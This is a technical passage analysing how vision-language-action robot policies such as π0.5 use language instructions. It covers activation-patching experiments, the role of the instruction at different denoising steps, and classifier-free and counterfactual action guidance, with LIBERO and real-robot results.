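Grant and colleagues did not match the noise in the simulated experiments that produced the 99.6% override rate. The rate still holds because the extra noise is unrelated to either task, so on average it doesn't make the actions look more like B's. On a real robot, which executes the actual values, the mismatch weakened the override and made the gripper commands too large, so the researchers reused A's noise in the physical trials.

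Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 replays a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed places in the workspace. The injection can't show that π0.5 normally does this, because even a policy that understood every word and tracked every object would replay A's commands if a tester overwrote its last layer with A's states. For the same reason, the override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 when they fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the data.

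Partial replacement is more informative, because the live images and instruction still contribute. In 35 episodes at each strength, a quarter-strength blend made π0.5 follow A in 4 episodes, and a half-strength blend in 34. The effective blend is stronger than these settings suggest, because layer 17 receives the blended output of layer 16 and the patch then blends in A again. At half strength, A's share is half after layer 16 and roughly three quarters after layer 17. The switch near the middle is roughly what one would expect from averaging two movements.

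### Controls for an unnatural state

To check whether any equally large change would have the same effect, Grant and colleagues replaced A's states with random vectors of the same length. In 50 LIBERO-Goal episodes, the actions were closer to A's half the time, as expected by chance, and no episode completed B. In a second experiment with 200 episodes, the actions were closer to A's 45.5% of the time. The content of A's states is therefore necessary for the override.

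They also measured how unusual the injected states were, using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance from the average by how much the states normally vary in each direction. At layer 16, the mean distance was 46.9 for injected states and 18.0 for ordinary ones. Only 0.4% of the injected states fell within the range that contained 95% of the ordinary states. The reference data came from six tasks and the injected states from four others, so some of the gap comes from the difference in tasks. Adding those four tasks to the reference data reduced the mean distance for injected states to 32.9, compared with 20.0 for ordinary states, and brought 9.1% of the injected states into the normal range. The random states were at least as unusual, so being unusual is not enough for a state to produce A's movement.

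### The trials on a real robot

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection with π0.5 on a UR10e industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 normal trials. The injection used two of these tasks, stacking a grey block on a blue one and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The table shows how often the arm did the task that the injected states came from.

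| What replaced the expert's states | Stacking states, told to move the toy | Toy states, told to stack |
|---|---|---|
| States from the other task | 26/26 | 18/26 |
| Nothing | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0/25 | 1/23 |

In the eight failures with the toy states, the arm first reached for the toy and did something else only after failing to grasp it.

Next, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With the injection, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air. When they swapped the two blocks, the arm stacked them in the wrong order. Without the injection, and with the instruction for the task that the states came from, π0.5 reached for the object in its new position.

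### What the injection leaves open about language

Cross-task injection shows that the states in the expert's last layers are sufficient to determine the motion. It doesn't show that the instruction has little influence on those states, because the recorded states combine the effects of A's images, A's instruction and the arm's position, and the patch overrides B's images as completely as B's words. The evidence that vision outweighs language comes from the whole-task tests, where the tester changed only the instruction.

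Grant and colleagues used a smaller patch to show that these layers can contain information about the goal that doesn't control which goal the robot pursues. A classifier could tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy using only 20 of layer 17's 1,024 dimensions. Copying those 20 dimensions from task A into a run of task B left B's success rate at 100% for three of the five task pairs. Copying all 1,024 reduced it to zero for four of the five.

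Intervening at the expert's input leaves the expert free to compute a movement from what it receives. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), the action expert received backbone states from another task while the robot stayed in its original scene. This resembles the key-and-value swap described earlier, but it replaces the whole prefix, so it can't separate the effects of the instruction positions from those of the image positions. π0.5 ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials with the swap and in none of 200 without it. It stopped completing the original task but never completed the other one. GR00T N1.7 also went from 200 successes on the original task to none, and it never completed the other task.

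To isolate the instruction's effect inside the action expert, a tester can record the expert's internal states under instructions A and B, using the same images, robot state and noise, and copy the states from one run into the other at one early layer. The later layers still process the copied states, and the patch can transfer only differences caused by the instruction.

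## Locating the instruction's influence among the denoising steps

Patching a layer of the action expert shows where in the network the instruction acts, but not at which denoising steps, because the layer runs at every step. Running an ordinary policy doesn't show this either, because it uses the same instruction throughout. To separate the steps, a tester has to compare two runs step by step or change the instruction partway through denoising.

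### How the gap between two runs develops

Start two runs from the same noise, one with instruction A and one with instruction B. Let x_k^A and x_k^B be their chunks after k steps, and let d_k = x_k^B − x_k^A be the gap between them, which is zero at the start. Subtracting one Euler update from the other gives

d_(k+1) = d_k + δ·[v(x_k^A, t_k, B) − v(x_k^A, t_k, A)] + δ·[v(x_k^B, t_k, B) − v(x_k^A, t_k, B)]

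The new gap is the old gap plus two changes. The direct effect, in the first pair of brackets, is the difference between the velocities under the two instructions for the same chunk. The drift effect, in the second pair, is the difference between the velocities for two chunks that have already diverged, under the same instruction. Measuring both takes one extra run of the expert per step, on A's chunk with B's keys and values. Using B's chunk as the reference instead can give a different split, so anyone reporting the split should state which chunk they used.

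Suppose an action is a single number, and the correct action is exactly 0 under A and exactly 1 under B. From any point x, the ideal velocity is then

v = (target − x) / (1 − t)

This is the distance left to cover divided by the time left. With ten steps, the gap develops as follows.

| Flow time at the start of the step | Old gap | Direct effect | Drift effect | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
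| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.0 | −0.9 | 1.0 |

The gap grows by 0.1 at every step, although the direct effect is ten times as large at the last step as at the first. Over the ten steps, the direct effects add up to 2.93, nearly three times the final gap, and the drift effects cancel the excess. A plot of the direct effect alone would make the instruction appear steadily more important.

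The effect of a large velocity difference at one step can also disappear completely. If the tester uses B only for the step that starts at t = 0.5 and A for all the others, the chunk moves 0.2 away from A's path. The next three steps shrink this gap to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the last step removes it. Near a boundary between two possible actions, small differences grow instead. Measuring the velocity difference at each step therefore doesn't show which steps determine the action.

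### Changing the instruction for some of the steps

A more direct test is to store the keys and values for both instructions and choose which set the expert uses at each denoising step. This applies the key-and-value swap described earlier to the whole prefix, but only for some of the steps.

1. Compute and store both sets for the same images and robot state.
2. From each noise array, run all the steps with A and then all the steps with B, as the two reference results.
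3. Run B for only the first k steps, for every k, and A for the rest.
4. Run B for only the last k steps, for every k.
5. Run B for a single step in the middle, or for a window of two or three steps.
6. Measure how far each run moves towards B's result, and count how often the chunk heads for B's object.

With ten denoising steps, there are 28 runs per noise array, made up of nine of each of the first two kinds, eight single-step runs not already covered, and the two references. At π0's measured speed, all the runs for 50 noise arrays take about 38 seconds.

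Giving the policy B only at the start is the same test as removing B from the end. If B in the first six steps produces B's action, those steps are enough to supply the goal, and the policy doesn't need B in the last four.

Changing the instruction late can give the expert an input that never occurred in training. After nine steps under A, the chunk is close to A's action, whereas the training blends for B at that flow time are close to B's actions. If the expert then fails to move the chunk towards B, the unfamiliar input may be the reason. Two of the earlier controls help to check for this: paraphrasing A in the same window, and measuring movement in directions unrelated to B.

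The effects of using B early and using B late need not add up to the effect of using it throughout. Let F_A and F_B be the functions that carry a chunk from step k to the end under each instruction. The part of the total that the two partial changes don't account for is

F_B(x_k^B) − F_B(x_k^A) − F_A(x_k^B) + F_A(x_k^A)

This is the same interaction as in the two-by-two test of the image and instruction positions. It is zero if the remaining steps have the same effect on the gap under both instructions, as in the single-target example. It is usually nonzero when the action can go to either of two objects.

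### A policy in which the last step decides

In the single-target example, the last of the ten steps starts at t = 0.9. The velocity at that point is the remaining distance divided by 0.1, and the update multiplies it by 0.1, so the chunk lands exactly on the target wherever it was before. Using B only in the last step therefore produces B's action in full, while using B in the first nine steps and A in the last produces A's action.

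This extreme result depends on there being exactly one correct action. Suppose the correct actions are spread around each target with a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 1 for the starting noise. The ideal velocity is then less steep near the end. Using B in only the last step produces 24% of the total change, and using it in the last five steps produces 85%. The early steps still contribute little, because the later ones undo most of their effect.

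### A policy in which the late steps come too late

Now suppose there are two possible actions, +1 and −1. Instruction A makes +1 nine times as likely as −1, and B reverses those odds. During denoising, the partly denoised chunk is itself evidence about where it is going. For a chunk at x, the evidence in favour of +1 over −1 is the ratio of the probabilities of finding it there:

ratio = exp(2xt / (1 − t)²)

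At x = t, a typical position for a chunk on its way to +1, this becomes exp(2t² / (1 − t)²). The ideal policy multiplies this ratio by the odds from the instruction. At t = 0.5 the ratio is about 7, so B's odds of 1 to 9 still make −1 more likely than +1. At t = 0.8 the ratio is exp(32), or about 80 trillion, and odds of 1 to 9 make almost no difference.

The table gives the percentage of noise draws that end at −1 when the tester changes the instruction at different flow times. The percentage is 10% with instruction A throughout and 90% with instruction B throughout. These percentages are for steps small enough to follow the flow exactly, so ten Euler steps would give somewhat different ones.

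| Flow time of the change | B before the change, A after | A before the change, B after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 10% |

Using B only from t = 0.8 onwards has no effect, while using it only up to that point has the full effect. The single-target policy shows the reverse pattern.

The early and late effects interact, even though the percentages in each row add up to 100 as if the effects were independent. Under B, 80% of noise draws end at a different action than under A. For a change at t = 0.5, 34.5% of draws are redirected whichever half B is in, another 11% are redirected if B is in the first half but not if it is in the second, and the remaining 34.5% are redirected only if B is there throughout. The average effects add up because the first and last of these groups happen to be the same size. If B made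 the two actions equally likely instead, B in the first half would lower the share of draws ending at +1 by 23 percentage points and B in the second half by 13, but B throughout would lower it by 40.

The two policies differ in how completely the instruction rules out the alternative. If B made +1 impossible instead of unlikely, no evidence from the chunk could outweigh it, and the two-target policy would become the single-target one. An instruction that only shifts the odds has to act before the chunk commits to a target, but one that leaves a single acceptable action can still redirect an ideal policy at the end. The instruction's influence is therefore not always concentrated in the early steps.

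This suggests that, in a real policy, the denoising steps at which the instruction has the most influence could vary between scenes. LIBERO-Goal resembles the single-target case because each trained instruction goes with one task. The two-target case is probably closer when the scene strongly suggests one task and the instruction only makes another somewhat more likely. The predictions for both cases are about ideal velocities, and a trained network may behave differently on action chunks it has never seen.

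### Precedents in image and video generation

The idea of changing the instruction partway comes from image generation, where researchers have switched the text prompt during denoising to find out when a picture's content becomes fixed. In the usual account, denoising settles the layout early and the details late.

Flow-matching video models show a similar pattern. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) had such models generate videos of a path through a maze and decoded their best guess of the finished video after each step. For a partly denoised sample x_t, in the notation used here, that guess is

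x_t + (1 − t)·v(x_t, t, o)

For the vast majority of random seeds, the model fixed a coarse route within the first few denoising steps, and the route visible at step 5 matched the final one.

A tester can compute the same guess for an action chunk, but a guess that settles early doesn't imply that later conditioning is irrelevant. In the single-target example, the guess equals A's action from the first step onward, yet replacing A with B in the last step redirects the action completely. The guess only estimates the final chunk if the instruction stays the same, so a tester must change the instruction to learn whether the chunk could still be redirected.

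Results for images may also not carry over to robots because, as Black and colleagues noted, a caption constrains an image far less than a robot's inputs constrain its actions.

### Outdated images in the early steps

No published experiment appears to swap the instruction between the denoising steps of a robot policy. *DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction at different moments during the task and found that π0, π0.5 and three other policies struggled to follow the new one. But each action chunk was still generated from a single instruction.

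The closest intervention on the denoising steps replaces the images partway through. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) run the backbone and the action expert in parallel to save time. While the backbone processes the current images, the expert begins denoising with the keys and values from the previous control cycle. It switches to the new ones as soon as they are ready.

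They tested this with π0 on a two-armed JAKA robot, running 50 trials on each of two tasks for each number of outdated steps. The last column gives the share of the difference between the old and new correct actions that would remain in the finished chunk. It comes from the single-target example with a spread of 0.2.

| Outdated steps | Block in bowl | Cup in bowl | Old target's remaining influence in the example |
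|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| 1 | 92% | 84% | 2% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 7% |
| 5 | 88% | 78% | 15% |
| 6 | 80% | 66% | 22% |
| 7 | 50% | 42% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 6% | 76% |

Across both tasks, success fell from 89 of 100 trials to 83 with five outdated steps, a difference that chance could easily produce. It fell to 73 with six outdated steps and to 46 with seven. Zhou and colleagues describe five steps as half of the denoising, which implies ten in total, but elsewhere they report only four for π0.

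The spread of 0.2 is arbitrary, so the last column is only an illustration. It does show that if the later steps correct the action towards a fairly narrow target, one would expect tolerance of outdated early steps, followed by a rapid collapse. One up-to-date step was far from enough, so the policy did not behave as if there were a single exact target.

Five outdated steps lowered average success on LIBERO only slightly, from 62.6% to 62.3%. Success rose from 72.8% to 77.4% on LIBERO-Goal and fell from 64.0% to 60.2% on LIBERO-Spatial.

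These results are weak evidence about the influence of language, because the instruction was the same in the old and new keys and values. The expert had the goal at every step and lacked only the latest images, which differed little from the previous ones. Between consecutive cycles, the keys had a cosine similarity of about 98% and the values about 97%. Changing the instruction could have a much larger effect on the early steps, since it can change which object the arm should approach.

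The same software would make the missing experiment easy to run. When an operator gives a new instruction, the next chunk starts denoising with the old instruction's keys and values. If the first five steps use these outdated keys and values, the chunk is the same as a run with instruction A in the first half and B in the second. In the two-target example, 56% of such chunks would still go to the old instruction's preferred action, compared with 10% if the new instruction were used from the start. To isolate the effect of the words, a tester could compute both sets of keys and values from current images, so that only the instruction is out of date.

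### Attention and prediction error at different flow times

In *StairVLA*, Yuan, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that early denoising combines the instruction and the images to set a coarse path, while late denoising mainly aligns the path with the images. Part of their evidence comes from the action tokens' attention, which they measured in a π0-style policy and a GR00T-style policy on 16 image-instruction pairs from LIBERO. They divided the denoising into 100 steps instead of the usual four to see the changes in detail.

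In the first expert layer of the π0-style policy, attention to the images rose substantially towards the end of denoising, and the share going to prompt-related tokens fell. But attention to the task instruction itself showed no clear trend in the example Yuan and colleagues plotted. In the GR00T-style policy, attention to the images fell towards the end, while attention to template text asking for the locations of key objects rose. They argue that these text positions contain visual information by then, because the whole backbone has already processed them. That is plausible, but it means two opposite trends both count as support for the same account. They also caution that attention does not measure causal influence, and that stronger evidence would require masking image or instruction tokens.

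They did mask the images in one test, on 256 LIBERO examples, and measured the error in the predicted velocity. Masking raised the error more at later flow times, though the effect shrank near the end. They take this as evidence that the policy depends more on the images late in denoising.

The same curve can arise without any change in how the policy uses the images. Suppose the actions that fit the available inputs have a standard deviation s. On the training blends, even the best possible velocity prediction then has an average squared error of

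s² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²)

If the images reduce s from 0.5 to 0.1, removing them raises the error by 0.24 at t = 0 and by 1.03 at t = 0.8, but doesn't raise it at t = 1. The increase grows at first because the velocity is the remaining distance divided by the remaining time, so the same uncertainty about the action produces a larger velocity error as the remaining time shrinks. It disappears at the end because the action can then be read from the blend itself. Any input that narrows down the action, including the instruction, would produce this pattern.

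The formula also fits a result from another paper. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) measured velocity error in several VLAs given all their inputs, and found that it rose steadily from noise to finished action. A tester who plots the error caused by a changed instruction against flow time should therefore expect it to rise, regardless of how much each step contributes to the final action.

The design that Yuan and colleagues built on this idea provides a third result. A large policy denoises a long sequence of actions up to flow time 0.97 and stores it. A small network, the refiner, then completes a few actions at a time using the latest images. Its only other input from the backbone is eight tokens that summarise the images and instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, this design completed 97.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary GR00T-style policy. Giving the refiner all the instruction tokens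 helped when it took over at a noisier stage, but didn't improve the best result.

This shows that a nearly finished chunk and a short summary can together give the last stage enough information about the goal. It doesn't show when the goal began to affect the chunk. At flow time 0.97, the chunk is almost entirely action rather than noise, so it would reveal the goal in both the single-target and the two-target example. The refiner was also trained separately, so an ordinary expert may still use the instruction at the end even though a refiner can work with less of it.

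### How much the action changes at each step

RoboPrompt steers policies by giving them a draft action to refine. Zou and colleagues studied how much denoising changes this draft and found that the change was uneven in both flow-matching and diffusion policies. A few steps could already move the action substantially, and when denoising started from a noisier draft, the final steps made only minor changes. The paper shows this as a curve and gives no numbers in the text.

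The distance a denoising step moves the action doesn't show whether the instruction caused the movement, because the images, the robot's state and the chunk's own shape can also move it. In RoboPrompt's main steering experiment, the instruction could not have selected the goal, because the demonstrations for all three goals, 46 per goal, had the same text. A step that moves the action only slightly can still be important. In the single-target example, all ten steps of an ordinary run move the chunk by the same amount, but only the last one determines the result when the instruction changes.

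In *DIA*, Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assign credit to individual denoising steps to train diffusion policies with rewards. They learn to predict the eventual reward from a partly denoised action, and credit each step with the change in that prediction. This works because their sampler draws fresh noise at each step. With a deterministic sampler and a fixed instruction, the partly denoised action already determines the finished one, so a perfect prediction would never change and every step would get zero credit. Changing the instruction between steps still gives an informative result with a deterministic sampler.

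The discrete cosine transform can also divide the direct effect by frequency. It rewrites a chunk as a sum of waves, from slow ones that describe the overall movement to fast ones that describe small corrections. Because the transform is linear, the decomposition into old gap, direct effect and drift effect holds separately for each frequency. Naming a different object should mostly change the slow waves. If an instruction changes only the fast ones, it is probably altering the smoothness of the movement rather than its destination.

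In *Frequency-Conditioned Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Niu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compute a similar difference at every denoising step as part of classifier-free guidance. For each frequency, they subtract the velocity predicted without the normal inputs from the velocity predicted with them. However, the comparison removes the images along with the instruction, and they don't report the size of the difference at each step.

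When they limited the amount that guidance adds at each frequency, the arm's average jerk, a measure of how abruptly its acceleration changes, fell from 0.442 to 0.193. Success on LIBERO was 97.9% with the limit and 97.8% without it. Much of the extra velocity evidently affected how roughly the arm moved and not whether it completed the task, so the overall size of a velocity difference can be misleading. In Niu and colleagues' real-robot data, the slowest three of 30 waves contained more than 99.9% of the energy of the actions, so a tester interested in where the arm ends up can start with those.

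### Policies with few steps or only one

The fewer denoising steps a policy takes, the less precisely a tester can locate the instruction's influence. GR00T N1.5 takes four steps, so the tester can change the instruction at only three points, flow times 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Running the sampler with more steps locates the influence more precisely but also changes the policy under test, so the tester should check that the actions under each instruction, A and B, stay about the same as with four steps.

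Developers have a strong reason to reduce the number of denoising steps. Pham and colleagues found that ten steps take up 70.1% of π0.5's computing time and 86.4% of SmolVLA's. Chen, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Mean-Flow based One-Step Vision-Language-Action*, train the expert to predict the average velocity over the whole path, so that a single evaluation turns noise into a finished chunk. In such a policy, the old gap and the drift effect are zero, and the direct effect is the entire difference between the two actions. A tester can't divide the instruction's influence among steps when there is only one, but can still trace it through the layers.

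## Amplifying the instruction with classifier-free guidance

An instruction may change a policy's actions in the right direction but too little to change which task the robot performs. Classifier-free guidance is meant to enlarge that change. The policy makes one prediction without the instruction and one with it, and the program extrapolates from the first past the second. Image generators use this method to make pictures match their captions more closely. On a robot, it may correct the weak response to the instruction, and it also tests whether the policy's output contains a usable signal from the words.

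### Guiding velocities and guiding finished chunks

In a flow-matching policy, guidance normally changes the velocity at every denoising step:

v_w = v(x_t, t, ∅) + w·[v(x_t, t, ℓ) − v(x_t, t, ∅)]

Here ℓ is the instruction and ∅ is the null instruction. Both predictions use the same images and robot state. Setting the guidance scale w to 0 gives a policy that ignores the instruction, setting it to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. In *ACG*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) write the same rule as (1 + λ) times the prediction with the instruction minus λ times the prediction without it, so their λ equals w − 1.

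The second version lets both runs finish and then combines the action chunks:

a_w = a_∅ + w·(a_ℓ − a_∅)

When guidance is applied to velocities, the predictions with and without the instruction both start from the same partly guided chunk at every step, so each depends on the guidance so far. Guiding finished chunks instead keeps the two runs separate and combines their results only at the end. The two versions give the same result from the same noise if the correct actions with and without the instruction follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Otherwise, the results can differ a lot. The version for finished chunks also works on policies that don't predict velocities, such as OpenVLA-OFT.

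Suppose an action is a single number and the instructed object is at −1. From the same noise, the policy outputs 0.8 without the instruction and 0.2 with it. The difference is −0.6, so the guided action is 0.8 − 0.6w.

| Guidance scale | Guided action |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary policy) | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −2.2 |

A scale of 3 gives exactly the right action in this state, but not in others. In a state where the instruction alone already brings the action to −1, the difference is −1.8 and a scale of 3 gives −4.6. A fixed scale therefore overshoots most in states where the instruction already has a strong enough effect without guidance.

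### The guidance difference measures the instruction effect

The difference a_ℓ − a_∅ is the paired difference from the single-state test, with the null instruction as one of the two instructions. At each denoising step, the difference in velocities is the direct effect of the words. If this difference is zero at every step, every guidance scale returns the same action. If it points away from the instructed object, guidance makes the error worse. For example, if the object is at −1 and the action is 0.2 under the null instruction and 0.8 under the real one, a scale of 1.5 gives 1.1, which is further from the object than 0.8.

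A tester can therefore predict where guidance will help by measuring the difference at saved states before running guided trials. The null instruction also needs checking, because if an empty string breaks the policy's movements, as it may in SmolVLA, the difference mostly reflects whether the movement works and depends little on which object the instruction names.

When guidance makes the robot switch to the instructed object, the ordinary policy's output must have contained a signal from the instruction that was too weak to determine the task. A good control is to give the guided policy another feasible instruction at the same guidance scale. The robot should then go to the object in that instruction.

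### When there are two valid actions

The averages 0.8 and 0.2 also fit the earlier two-cup case if the policy chooses the right-hand cup in 90% of noise draws without the instruction and 60% with it. If the flow preserves the order of the noise, the instruction switches 30% of draws from right to left and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows how a scale of 1.5 affects the draws, assuming ideal velocities and small denoising steps.

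| | Ends at −2 | Ends at −1 (left cup) | Ends at +1 (right cup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no guidance | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Guidance on finished chunks | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Guidance on velocities | 0% | about 54% | about 46% |

Guidance on finished chunks sends no additional draws to the left. It only makes the draws that the instruction had already redirected overshoot, because the difference is zero in all the others. Guidance on velocities redirects more draws. Early in denoising, the chunk could still go to a different cup, so the two predictions differ and guidance can change which cup it reaches. Near the end, the predictions agree, so guidance no longer changes the velocity and the chunk ends at a cup.

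Extrapolation can also produce an action between valid ones. Suppose there is also a middle cup at 0, and the policy goes to the right-hand cup without an instruction and to the middle cup when told to. Applying a guidance scale of 1.5 to the finished action chunks gives −0.5, halfway between the middle and left cups.

In terms of probabilities, Park and colleagues define the target of guidance as

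p(a | o, ℓ) · [p(a | o, ℓ) / p(a | o, ∅)]^λ

rescaled to add up to 1. In the two-cup case, this puts 62% of draws at the left cup, so even guidance on velocities doesn't reach the target exactly. One version of the paper by Fang and colleagues derives their rule for finished chunks from the same kind of reweighting. The derivation works for Gaussians with equal covariance, but reweighting two valid actions can never produce an action at −2.

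Overshooting is often less serious on a real robot than in the toy example. A chunk covers a second of motion or less, so exaggerating it may only move the hand faster, and the policy generates the next chunk from new images. Guidance over several cycles can also move the hand to a position where the policy is more likely to reach for the other cup even without guidance. This is probably how guidance on finished chunks can change the task at all.

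### Both predictions need the same noise

If the two finished chunks come from unrelated noise, guidance amplifies the noise as well. When both action distributions have the same spread, the spread of the guided action grows by a factor of

√((w − 1)² + w²)

That is 1.58 at a scale of 1.5 and 3.6 at a scale of 3, even if the instruction has no effect. In the two-cup case, 6% of draws would by chance go left without the instruction and right with it. Guidance would then send the hand to +2, away from the instructed cup. Using the same noise in both runs removes this problem to the extent that the noise acts the same way in each.

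When guidance combines velocities, both predictions share the same noise because they use the same partly denoised chunk. The formulas in *ACG* and *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) combine velocities this way. Fang and colleagues combine finished chunks and don't say whether the two runs start from the same noise. When the second prediction comes from a separately trained network, even shared noise may not cancel well, because the two networks can turn the same noise into different movements.

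### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang and colleagues call their method Counterfactual Action Guidance. It pairs an ordinary VLA with one of two sources for the prediction without language:

- The training-free version runs the same VLA again without the instruction.
- The vision-only version uses a second model, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations but without instructions. For π0.5, this took 30,000 training steps with a batch size of 32.

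They tested both on LIBERO-CF. Each cell below gives the percentage of trials with the instructed object or task, then the percentage with the old training object or task.

| Policy and score | No guidance | Training-free | Vision-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, contact | 30.8 / 65.6 | 40.5 / 59.8 | 46.3 / 52.2 |
| π0.5, completion | 13.2 / 60.9 | 16.8 / 43.5 | 21.7 / 36.2 |
| π0, contact | 28.8 / 63.0 | 31.9 / 59.3 | 37.3 / 52.0 |
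| π0, completion | 9.6 / 45.0 | 9.6 / 27.6 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| X-VLA, contact | 37.3 / 56.1 | 39.7 / 55.6 | 41.0 / 51.6 |
| X-VLA, completion | 13.8 / 39.3 | 19.5 / 42.6 | 17.1 / 31.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising), contact | 4.7 / 83.6 | 5.8 / 81.9 | 11.3 / 65.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no denoising), completion | 0.4 / 78.6 | 0.9 / 76.3 | 2.1 / 41.0 |

Guidance made every policy touch the instructed object more often. Since π0.5's weights and the scenes stayed the same, its output must have contained more information about the instructed object than its ordinary behaviour shows.

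But guidance reduced completion of the training task more than it increased completion of the instructed task. With the vision-only model, it lowered π0.5's completion of the training task by 24.7 percentage points and raised completion of the instructed task by 8.5. If no trial completed both tasks, the share that completed neither rose from about 26% to 42%. For π0, the training-free version cut completion of the training task by 17.4 points without raising completion of the instructed task. A lower rate of shortcuts by itself is therefore not evidence of better instruction following.

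The results for OpenVLA-OFT fit the formula. Outside LIBERO-Goal, this policy still completes most trials without the instruction, so its actions with and without the instruction probably differ little. The training-free version of guidance barely changed its results, even at twice the scale. For X-VLA, the text says training-free guidance reduced completions of the training task, but the published numbers rise from 39.3% to 42.6%.

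### Choosing the scale and paying for the second prediction

Fang and colleagues tried a range of scales on π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. Larger scales steadily increased contact with the instructed object, but past a certain point they made manipulation worse. The best scales were 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. X-VLA also used 1.5. If the researchers chose these scales using the same tasks they reported results on, the gains are slightly overstated. Testing on instructions that weren't used to choose the scale would avoid this.

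Guidance also slows inference. The training-free version can encode the images once, but it needs two backbone passes and two sets of denoising steps. At the speeds Black and colleagues measured for π0, doing the two runs one after the other takes about 132 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 73 without guidance. Using a separate vision-only model means encoding the images again, which brings the total to 146 milliseconds, and requires memory for a second set of weights. Running both predictions in parallel saves time if the hardware has room for them.

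### The real-robot trials

On a Franka robot arm, Fang and colleagues compared π0.5 with and without guidance from a vision-only model in eight scenes, including the one with three white cups. Each scene had one task with 20 demonstrations and two other tasks with at most one demonstration each. The table covers only those two other tasks, with ten trials each, so every number is out of 20.

| Scene | Attempted the instructed task, π0.5 | With guidance | Completed it, π0.5 | With guidance |
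|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, Sprite or Fanta can | 19 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Tape, mustard or Pringles | 14 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Middle, left or right cup | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Corn can on table, plate or in bowl | 13 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Cup onto cup, plate or into basket | 17 | 19 | 4 | 13 |
| Cup, Rubik's Cube or basketball | 13 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| Move a cup, then pour one of three drinks | 15 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
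| Apple and banana in a given order, or apple only | 8 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| **Total out of 160** | **104** | **129** | **61** | **92** |

Completion rose from 38% to 58%, an increase too large to attribute to chance if the trials were independent. Successes on the well-practised tasks went from 62 to 66 out of 80, so guidance did not harm performance there.

The method barely helped with the white cups. When told to pick up the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in 7 of 10 trials with guidance and 8 of 10 without. When told to pick up the right cup, it went for the middle one in 5 trials with guidance and 7 without. The words "left" and "right" apparently changed π0.5's actions so little that guidance had little to amplify.

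When the same cup could go to three destinations, guidance raised attempts at the right task only from 17 to 19, but completions rose from 4 to 13. Most of the gain therefore came after the robot had headed for the right task. Unguided π0.5 often failed to release the cup at its destination. Guidance may have strengthened the instruction's effect at that stage, or it may have improved the movement for reasons unrelated to language. Replacing the vision-only model with a second VLA that also receives the instruction would help distinguish these explanations, because most of the language difference between the two models would then cancel.

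In the apple-and-banana scene, guidance helped π0.5 stop at the right point. When the instruction named only the apple, π0.5 went on to add the banana, as in its demonstrations, in 8 of 10 trials without guidance and 3 with it. When the instruction reversed the order of the two fruits, guidance raised correct attempts from 6 to 7 but lowered completions from 5 to 4.

### Why training with missing instructions made things worse

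Models are usually prepared for guidance with instruction dropout, which replaces the instruction with the null instruction in a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without an instruction. Fang and colleagues tried this on π0.5 and got the worst results in their comparison. Each cell gives the percentage for the instructed object or task, followed by the percentage for the one from training.

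| Set-up | CF-Spatial, contact | CF-Spatial, completion | CF-Long, contact | CF-Long, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 39.3 / 61.3 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 15.8 / 50.4 |
| Guidance, one model trained with dropout | 9.5 / 89.3 | 3.7 / 86.5 | 34.0 / 83.1 | 2.7 / 71.3 |
| Guidance, ordinary VLA for both predictions | 52.0 / 45.3 | 27.3 / 33.3 | 60.7 / 56.7 | 20.9 / 36.7 |
| Guidance, vision-only model trained with LoRA | 52.3 / 47.5 | 27.7 / 37.1 | 64.9 / 59.6 | 26.4 / 41.6 |
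| Guidance, fully fine-tuned vision-only model | 50.7 / 45.2 | 31.6 / 36.0 | 64.2 / 61.1 | 26.7 / 41.8 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It worked about as well as full fine-tuning except for completion on CF-Spatial.

Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to dropout weakening the policy's dependence on the instruction. This is plausible on LIBERO, where most layouts already identify the task. Dropout adds examples in which the network must choose the task from the scene, so it trains the vision shortcut that guidance is supposed to counteract, in the weights that both predictions share. If the model then reaches for the training object with or without the instruction, the difference between the predictions is close to zero and guidance barely changes the action. A separate vision-only model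 avoids this because training it doesn't change the VLA's weights.

The ablation doesn't prove this explanation. The unguided baseline is the official π0.5 checkpoint, while the dropout model was fine-tuned further, which could have weakened its response to language even without dropout. Testing a model given the same fine-tuning without dropout, and the dropout model without guidance, would settle the matter.

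If the explanation is right, instruction dropout should do less harm when several tasks share each scene. The network would then learn a mixture of the possible tasks from the examples without an instruction, and using the instruction would still reduce its training error on the rest. LIBERO-Goal would be a good benchmark for testing this.

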